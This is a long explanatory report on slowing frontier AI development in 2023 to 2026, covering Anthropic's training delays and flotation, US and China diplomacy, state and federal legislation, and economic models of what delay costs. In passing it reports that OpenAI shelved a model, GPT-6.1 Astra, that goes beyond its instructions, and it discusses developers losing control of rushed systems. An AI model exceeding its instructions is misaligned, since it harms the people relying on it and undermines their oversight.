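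Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much each measure would achieve. Eli Lifland forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a much longer slowdown. These are his median estimates:

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts at least six weeks late | Anthropic's decision | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
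| 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout | Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Proposed law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |

The six-week delay has little effect in his model because other research continues. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low, and says the effect of the longer wait is highly uncertain. Even if he is wrong by a factor of five, the delay that made the headlines would put off dangerous AI by only about two weeks.

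### The prospectus and the flotation

Anthropic had disclosed what was probably the same delay before the essay appeared. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property against theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* adds that the company warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the filing is better evidence than an essay that a delay really happened.

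The filing also suggests a less altruistic motive for protecting the weights, which are among a company's most valuable assets. Guarding them from thieves makes business sense, but it also keeps a dangerous model from people who might misuse it, so readers cannot tell from either document which reason mattered more.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, read the prospectus closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down on its own. By his reading, the business plan depended on using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not. He also estimated that Anthropic had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which would make a long pause very expensive. The 14-day wait that was announced a month later went a little further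 than he expected.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. They were priced at $83 and closed at $97.17. According to WGCU, the flotation raised more than $107 billion including a private placement, the largest sum ever. Investors paid more than the company had first asked, although they knew about the delay. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

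A listed company must report its results to shareholders who may be impatient. But Mowshowitz notes that a special class of share lets Anthropic's founders keep most control, so short-term investors can't easily force them to hurry. If Anthropic rushes anyway, the prospectus suggests the reason would be competition rather than pressure over its next results.

### What the companies released meanwhile

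Anthropic kept selling new models throughout. *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, lists Claude Opus 5.5, released ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released ten days before the flotation. Anthropic did delay the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. In October Amodei wrote that the company had earlier held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. If that is accurate, holding back Mythos was a greater sacrifice than the delay to pretraining.

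Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site. Google claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding ability. The releases show that Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models while Anthropic waited, as the rivalry explanation predicts. They don't show that Google skipped any tests, and a company can release finished models quickly while training new ones slowly.

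On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they proposed shared safety standards and limits, adjustable over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down brings a competitive disadvantage.

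### The race to the top

Amodei justifies taking part in the race by arguing that a careful company can raise everyone's standards. Others can copy its published safety research, its reports on risk help the public to supervise the industry, and its good practices attract the best staff. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people have told them. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure also produces a race to the bottom. He also acknowledges a tension, because a company has more influence on others' standards when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field.

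Some evidence supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies resembling Anthropic's within eight months of its first one, and OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators within days. The recruiting story is plausible because a few hundred researchers are scarce enough to have bargaining power. But he is the only source for that story, and his company benefits from it. Governments were also asking for such policies when they appeared in 2023 and 2024. Companies have moved in the other direction too. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to follow careless rivals, and Anthropic then withdrew the promise that had most clearly distinguished it.

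Mowshowitz makes the strongest objection, that a company trying to lead in order to set an example induces others to race for superintelligence as well as for better safety. If the best available standards are still far too low, he argues, a slight gain in care does not justify the added speed. He also notes, and Amodei concedes, that a company can set an example from second place. He welcomed the commitment on evaluators but reports that neither company has given them the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

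Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to NDTV, he left before his shares vested, so he had a financial reason to stay. That makes his warning more likely to be sincere, though no more likely to be correct. If Anthropic puts pressure on its rivals by attracting recruits with its safety practices, it should come under similar pressure when researchers leave because they think the work is too dangerous.

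Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much a careful company can reduce the risks of AI. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. He thinks Anthropic's good example helps, but far too little. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei has not explained why he is confident of building AI safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

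### Regulatory capture

Other critics think Anthropic wants regulation because it would profit from it. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, said rules for companies that can afford many lawyers let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei writes pages about making AI trustworthy but none about the officials who would have the power to stop it.

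The founders have a great deal to gain, with a combined stake worth nearly $150 billion at the flotation price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the second essay, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Some of the essay also worked as advertising. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software bought from other firms, and the share prices of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, Mynavi News reports.

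The details of the proposal fit regulatory capture less well. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The authorities could stop Anthropic from training or using its own models, individual states could pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the rules could still be sued for negligence. A firm that wanted only protection would usually ask for a ban on stricter state laws and for immunity from negligence suits if it complied.

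The waiting period might even hurt the leading company. It would cover a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase Congress has not defined. If it means greater than those of any existing model, the leader would have to wait while its competitors caught up. If it covers every new model at each company, the leader would keep its lead. As with the large mill owners and the Factory Acts, a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad.

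### Why the companies slowed down

Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses, since the company stopped after something had gone wrong and restarted some of the work within weeks. Incidents probably also explain Anthropic's August pause. Amodei's statement that no incident caused the November delay is harder to assess, because in September he had named OpenAI's incident as one of two reasons to slow down and told every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. His later statement is accurate only if it refers to the immediate cause of the November delay.

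Concern about liability may have contributed to a pause. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that people might sue it over harm its models caused, and any company whose software enters other people's computers has reason to seek legal advice. No public document shows that such advice led to a pause, though companies rarely publish it.

Anthropic's behaviour closely fits the size of its lead. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, but six waits of 14 days would use up nearly all of it if the nearest rival never waited. Anthropic asks for the longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, only as a law that applies to everyone. A company that wanted to be careful but feared being overtaken would behave this way, and so would a company that wanted to look careful without giving up much.

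Anthropic's delay also coincided with trouble at its main competitor. RogerDearnaley, a commenter replying to StanislavKrym, suggested that OpenAI had had to slow down by about as much that autumn, and that Chinese companies were falling behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Nobody outside the company saw the original timetable. Embedded evaluators could check such claims if Anthropic showed them its plans in advance and let them publish their findings.

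None of this rules out ethical motives. A six-week delay may reflect hundreds of hours of argument, and the people who signed the July letter had little to gain by it. But Amodei had already decided that Anthropic would go on building, so its staff were deciding how fast and how carefully to proceed. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to being evidence against the rivalry explanation, because OpenAI withheld a finished model while Google was releasing new ones. But that decision made commercial as well as ethical sense, since few businesses would pay for an assistant that goes beyond its instructions.

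## Governments and the race for AI, 2023 to 2026

Amodei's pacing essays ended with requests to governments, because only governments could make his competitors slow down too. A government can end a race between its own firms with one binding rule, as Parliament eventually did for match manufacturers. But governments also have rivals abroad, and between 2023 and 2026 several came to treat AI less as a shared danger and more as a contest.

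### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration named no country as a rival and was not binding. But governments were already competing. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had said a week before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate.

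At the next large summit in Europe, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the new American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. He said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", though he added that some safety concerns remained valid. He argued that strict rules could kill a young industry and protect its largest firms, a case for light regulation that did not depend on foreign rivals. He also warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian governments, a clear reference to China.

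China and dozens of other countries signed the summit's closing statement. The United States and Britain did not, and Britain complained that the statement did not cover national security adequately. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### The American plan and the European delay

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which began by stating that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Most of its measures were meant to speed up AI development, for example by easing permits for data centres and steering federal money away from states with AI rules the administration considered burdensome. But the plan also called for research into how models work, government tests of frontier models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Rivalry can justify some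 kinds of caution, since a government that plans to rely on AI in a war needs to know whether it works.

The European Union retreated for a different reason. Under its AI Act of 2024, companies whose systems select job applicants or assess borrowers were due to take on strict duties in August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that came into force on 27 July moved these "high-risk" duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for some systems. The European Commission's main argument was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, which would have been a problem even for a company with no competitors. But the Commission also presented the delay as part of a campaign to make Europe more competitive, after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, on how far its economy had fallen behind America's. So competition was part of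 the explanation, though it was mostly competition for investment and customers.

### Trump's answer to the pacing essays

In September 2026, Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) quotes his reply, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and reports his warning that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage.

He had other reasons to dislike a slowdown. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027, so the whole economy would be affected if a few companies slowed down. AI shares fell after Amodei's first essay. Congressional elections were seven weeks away, and a president might have opposed a slowdown even if China had had no AI industry.

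American policy on chips also fits badly with the idea of a single-minded race. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, though none had been shipped by then. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But the administration resists safety rules because China might catch up, so it has to explain why it would sell China the chips to do so. In November, after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, the administration became stricter and restricted Chinese developers' access to chips they rent in other countries.

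On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for AI). According to the Associated Press, the companies promised to police themselves, each with internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

As in the game with two developers, auditors will be enough only if each company prefers to be careful when the others are. Otherwise the accord would also need a penalty, which it does not have.

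### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Its first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their summit in Washington later that month, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents.

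The name of the dialogue was in dispute. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), kept the term "AI". More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would have to tell the other.

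Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. He said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that this had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies still had to keep their lead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

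In a war, people may be involved in decisions without deliberating much about them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a list of targets, for example, has no time to deliberate.

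Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He also told NBC that at least minimal safeguards would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*).

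The two governments set the dialogue's next session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests also discussing what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to a common rule. Exchanging methods is easier because neither side has to give up any of its lead.

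### China's account of its aims

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI. Neither document makes superintelligence the goal.

Xi presents China as a partner to countries that fear being left behind. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He also encouraged countries to use open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, according to Asia Times (2026). Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should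 work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

These aims also suit China's interests. Chinese companies gain users abroad by releasing open models, and a norm of equal access would be an argument against American restrictions on chips. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared losing.

According to Open Magazine, China responded to the calls for pacing by promoting cooperation, but it rejected the idea that governing AI is a contest that China must not win. Its objection is understandable, because Amodei's plan starts with limits agreed among democracies and he has long supported the restrictions on chips. To Beijing this may look much like the Baruch Plan, under which the Soviet Union would have accepted controls while the United States still had its atomic bombs.

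China's own rules weaken the claim that regulating AI means losing to China. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them and pass a security assessment. Officials use these rules largely to control political content, so the rules are not evidence that officials worry about catastrophe. But the rules delay products, and China's leaders have evidently decided that they can still compete despite the delay.

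### State laws and Congress

American states have kept passing AI laws despite pressure from the White House. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois (SB 315) have also regulated frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the attempts to stop such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court.

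The White House has even opposed a Republican's bill. The bill, proposed by the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The administration called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

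State politicians are not responsible for national defence, so their laws give some idea of what governments would do if they worried less about foreign rivals. Those laws fit the rivalry explanation, but states also have less to lose. If Utah's rules slowed the whole industry, most of the losses would fall on people outside Utah.

The industry's main objection is the cost of obeying many different laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that inconsistent rules are especially hard on small businesses. His group estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

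In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll doesn't show that these voters all wanted the same thing, but it does suggest that politicians who think only about the next election now have a reason to pay attention to AI. Three of the main proposals differ in how much power they would give the government:

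| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, in the House | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists |

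*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate draft's terms. The FRONTIER Act originally overrode state rules as well, but on 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced a change that would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change.

Trump can veto any of these bills. By Lau and colleagues' seat counts, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Even supporters of regulation often accept that there is a race. A new cross-party group of House members, for example, wants to reduce the dangers of AI without sacrificing American leadership.

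### Winning first in order to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and then improve itself very quickly. The resulting superintelligence, he wrote, would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. He warned that if China built it first, it might use that advantage to make its form of government permanent.

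His argument also rests on safety. If the United States is two years ahead when the dangerous stage begins, it can spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead, but with a lead of two months it has almost no time for this work. He therefore wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets much better and the government to take a leading role. He thought that once China saw that it would lose, Washington could offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting controls.

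Amodei agrees with part of this. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in AI, then offer other countries its benefits if they agreed not to compete with the coalition. By 2026 he wanted companies in those democracies to start slowing down before they had won the race.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the country in the lead will use its lead to be careful. In 1950 Truman hurriedly approved the hydrogen bomb programme, although Herbert York later argued that the United States could safely have waited. A government that has told its voters for years that it must win may find it hard to announce that it is now far enough ahead to stop. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in AI's growth through an AI-focused investment fund, though he started it after publishing his argument.

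### The race as a story

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Such talk makes other countries suspicious, discourages cooperation and makes careful debate look like a luxury. It can also start a real race, in which developers neglect safety. Even a victory would be dangerous, because it would concentrate power. They recommended describing AI as something countries could develop together for shared benefits.

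In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government had been racing to build superintelligence, and argued that American companies and officials had used the supposed race to resist regulation. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI told the White House that America could lose to China unless American developers could train models on copyrighted work, and asked for relief from state AI laws. Both changes would have helped OpenAI with or without Chinese competition.

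The argument may still be true even if it is convenient. Chinese companies do build very capable models, and their success since early 2025 has made it harder to dismiss the competition as a fiction. Talk of a race may also have helped to create one, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, because American restrictions gave the Chinese government a strong reason to develop its own chips. If so, the race began partly as a choice, but the US government can't end it just by talking about it differently.

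### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that these same assumptions make racing self-defeating, for three reasons. A country that expects to lose everything if its rival finishes first may attack before that happens. Developers in a hurry are more likely to lose control of what they build. If they keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions as easily as they could defeat a foreign army.

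They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the other does. An example shows when this is right. Suppose each government values winning at 100, joint restraint at 60, and either defeat or catastrophe at 0. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Both hold back | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race |
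|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 60 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 per cent | 60 | 50 | 0 | 25 |

If the risk is 20 per cent, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the risk is 50 per cent, each should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 71 per cent chance that the other will too. Racing stops being the better choice in every case when the risk reaches 40 per cent, the point at which racing alone is worth as much as joint restraint.

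People who think the risk is small can therefore agree with the logic of *The Manhattan Trap* and still want to race. The argument also depends on leaders understanding the danger. A president who considers the technology "almost completely good", as Trump described it to the Shenzhen summit, will put the risk far below 40 per cent. Even if the risk is 50 per cent, a government that doesn't trust its rival should race.

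### Three facts in dispute

A policy of winning first needs a long lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, while Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips. Both could be right, because knowledge of how to build a model spreads much faster than the ability to manufacture chips. But the time available for safety work depends on the lead in models, which Lifland thinks is far too short.

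The disagreement about Beijing's goal is harder to settle from public statements, since a government planning to build a decisive weapon would be unlikely to announce it. Its chip purchases may be better evidence. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips. If Xi expected superintelligence within two or three years and thought it would decide who ruled the world, he would presumably want every good chip he could get. However, Nvidia says it has halted H200 shipments to China, and Chinese developers have rented chips abroad, so the low orders are only weak evidence that Beijing is in less of a hurry than Washington believes.

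Any agreement to slow down would also need a way to detect cheating. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and check where they are. Nvidia already plans to make some cloud companies abroad verify the location of their chips, after allegations that one of its large customers helped to supply restricted chips to China. But better methods may let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips. An outsider also can't easily tell whether a company is using a finished model to build the next one, so a limit on very large data centres would be much easier to verify than a waiting period like the one Anthropic is trying out.

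## What delay costs and what deliberation gains

Every proposal to slow AI down, from Anthropic's six weeks to a treaty with China, assumes that the extra time does more good than harm. So does the argument that competition crowds out ethics, because losing time for deliberation would hardly matter if deliberation achieved nothing. People who favour speed think delay leads to deaths, and some have tried to estimate how many.

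### The case for speed

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that lasting growth has to come from better technology, because the only other sources are population, which is shrinking in rich countries, and natural resources, which are limited. He thinks AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down would lead to deaths it could have prevented. He calls such deaths "a form of murder".

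A critic in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. The question about medicine is harder to dismiss now, because biologists use the same general models that companies have begun to delay. But Andreessen's charge of "murder" is too broad, since it would also apply to anyone who invests in video games instead of vaccines.

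Andreessen has a better argument, based on the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. If so, companies may have too little reason to hurry, because nearly all the benefit of their work goes to other people. Critics also complain that companies ignore harm to outsiders. A company that ignores both the benefits and the harms to others could move too slowly or too fast, depending on which are larger.

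There is good evidence that economic growth saves lives in poor countries. In *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated that more than half a million children in developing countries died in 1990 because economic growth there had been so slow during the 1980s. The effect is weaker in rich countries, and the estimate is no guide to which technologies to speed up.

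Economists also disagree about what growth implies for safety. Charles Jones argues that as people get richer, they come to value another year of life more than further consumption, so it can make sense to grow more slowly and safely. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner argued that humanity could already build terrible weapons but was not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and that faster growth would shorten this dangerous period. His argument is weaker if the faster growth comes from the dangerous technology itself.

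### Drug approval and thalidomide

The best measurements of the harm caused by caution come from medicine, where caution has also prevented harm. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies around the world had malformed limbs or other damage before the company withdrew it in Germany in late 1961. The drug never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept asking the American distributor for more evidence. Each request restarted the period the law gave her agency to decide.

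In 1962 Congress removed the deadline and required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the result. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. From earlier trends in prescriptions and spending on doctors, he calculated that without the change they would have kept introducing about 41 a year. He estimated that patients saved some money by not buying useless drugs but lost far more from the absence of useful ones, with a net cost equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

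Peltzman pointed out that the older law had already kept thalidomide off the market, so the disaster is a poor argument for the extra caution of the 1962 law. But his estimate leaves out any effect of that law on safety. According to Reason, a longer version of the study did consider the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two more years of tests.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for the entire unexplained fall. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies, researchers might have run out of easy discoveries, and companies would have adopted better safety tests anyway. They compared the United States with Britain, which had different rules, and concluded that the American law had reduced innovation but was not the only cause of the fall. Peltzman's own rough figures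 suggest much the same, with American companies introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as British companies in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

This history suggests that institutions do not always hurry. A drug regulator who wants to avoid blame may be too cautious, because the victims of a harmful drug will appear in the newspapers, while patients who die for lack of an unapproved drug seldom know that it exists. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Companies still ran large trials, and saved time mostly by overlapping the stages and building factories before they had the results.

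### A break-even rule

A simple rule allows a comparison of the two kinds of loss. A delay pays if

fall in the risk of disaster × lives lost in a disaster > lives saved per year × years of delay

Suppose a disaster would kill all 8 billion people, and the technology would save 1 million lives a year. A year's delay loses 1 million lives, so to save as many on average, it has to reduce the risk of disaster by 1 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.0125 percentage points. If the technology would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, the delay has to reduce the risk by 0.75 points. The table gives the necessary reduction, in percentage points, for other delays.

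| Lives saved per year | Six weeks | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0014 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| 10 million | 0.014 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 60 million | 0.086 | 0.75 | 7.5 |

The rule also determines how effective a review must be to justify a delay. If the risk is 5 per cent and a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths, a year-long review must have at least a 15 per cent chance of finding and removing the danger. If the risk is only 0.5 per cent, even a perfect review would not justify the delay.

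People who expect great benefits from AI should therefore demand more from a delay than sceptics do. But their estimates of AI's benefits and risks are probably linked. A system that could end nearly all death, including from old age, would have to be extraordinarily capable, and so more dangerous if it went wrong than one that only improved cancer screening.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

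Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, now makes the most careful case for accepting some of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting isn't safe either. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and says a full judgement would have to include much else.

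He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would permanently give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is to launch now or never, and failure kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk of failure, so it does for any risk below 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent.

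But people can also launch later, after more research on safety. These are some of the waits that maximise life expectancy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* if future years count as much as present ones:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10 per cent | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
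| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting gains nothing if research makes no progress, and the wait can be short if progress is very fast. A yearly fall of 10 per cent means that a risk of 20 per cent drops to 18 per cent in the first year. At that rate, the model's recommended time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, which is still a high risk.

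Discounting the future usually lengthens the optimal wait, because the danger comes at once while the reward for success is centuries of life in the distant future. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 0.1 per cent a year. In the model, it is then best to launch immediately if there is no discounting, and to wait 142 years if the discount rate is 3 per cent. If life after a successful launch would also be much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch.

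One of Bostrom's simplifications makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. At that rate, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. Death rates will rise as today's population ages, but 1 per cent a year is closer to the truth for the next decade. With a 1 per cent death rate and a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, his formula gives an optimal wait of more than eight years instead of eight months.

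In more elaborate versions of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can test the real thing. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing before general use, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause that comes too early may persuade people that pauses are pointless. He lists other ways a pause could make things worse. Research might move to armies or to less careful countries, stockpiled chips might cause a sudden jump when the pause ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent. In any of these cases the risk might not fall at all, and then the delay would fail the break-even test however few lives were lost because of it.

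He prefers that the leading developer use its own lead to pause and take precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He acknowledges that current leads are only a few months.

### Future generations and justice

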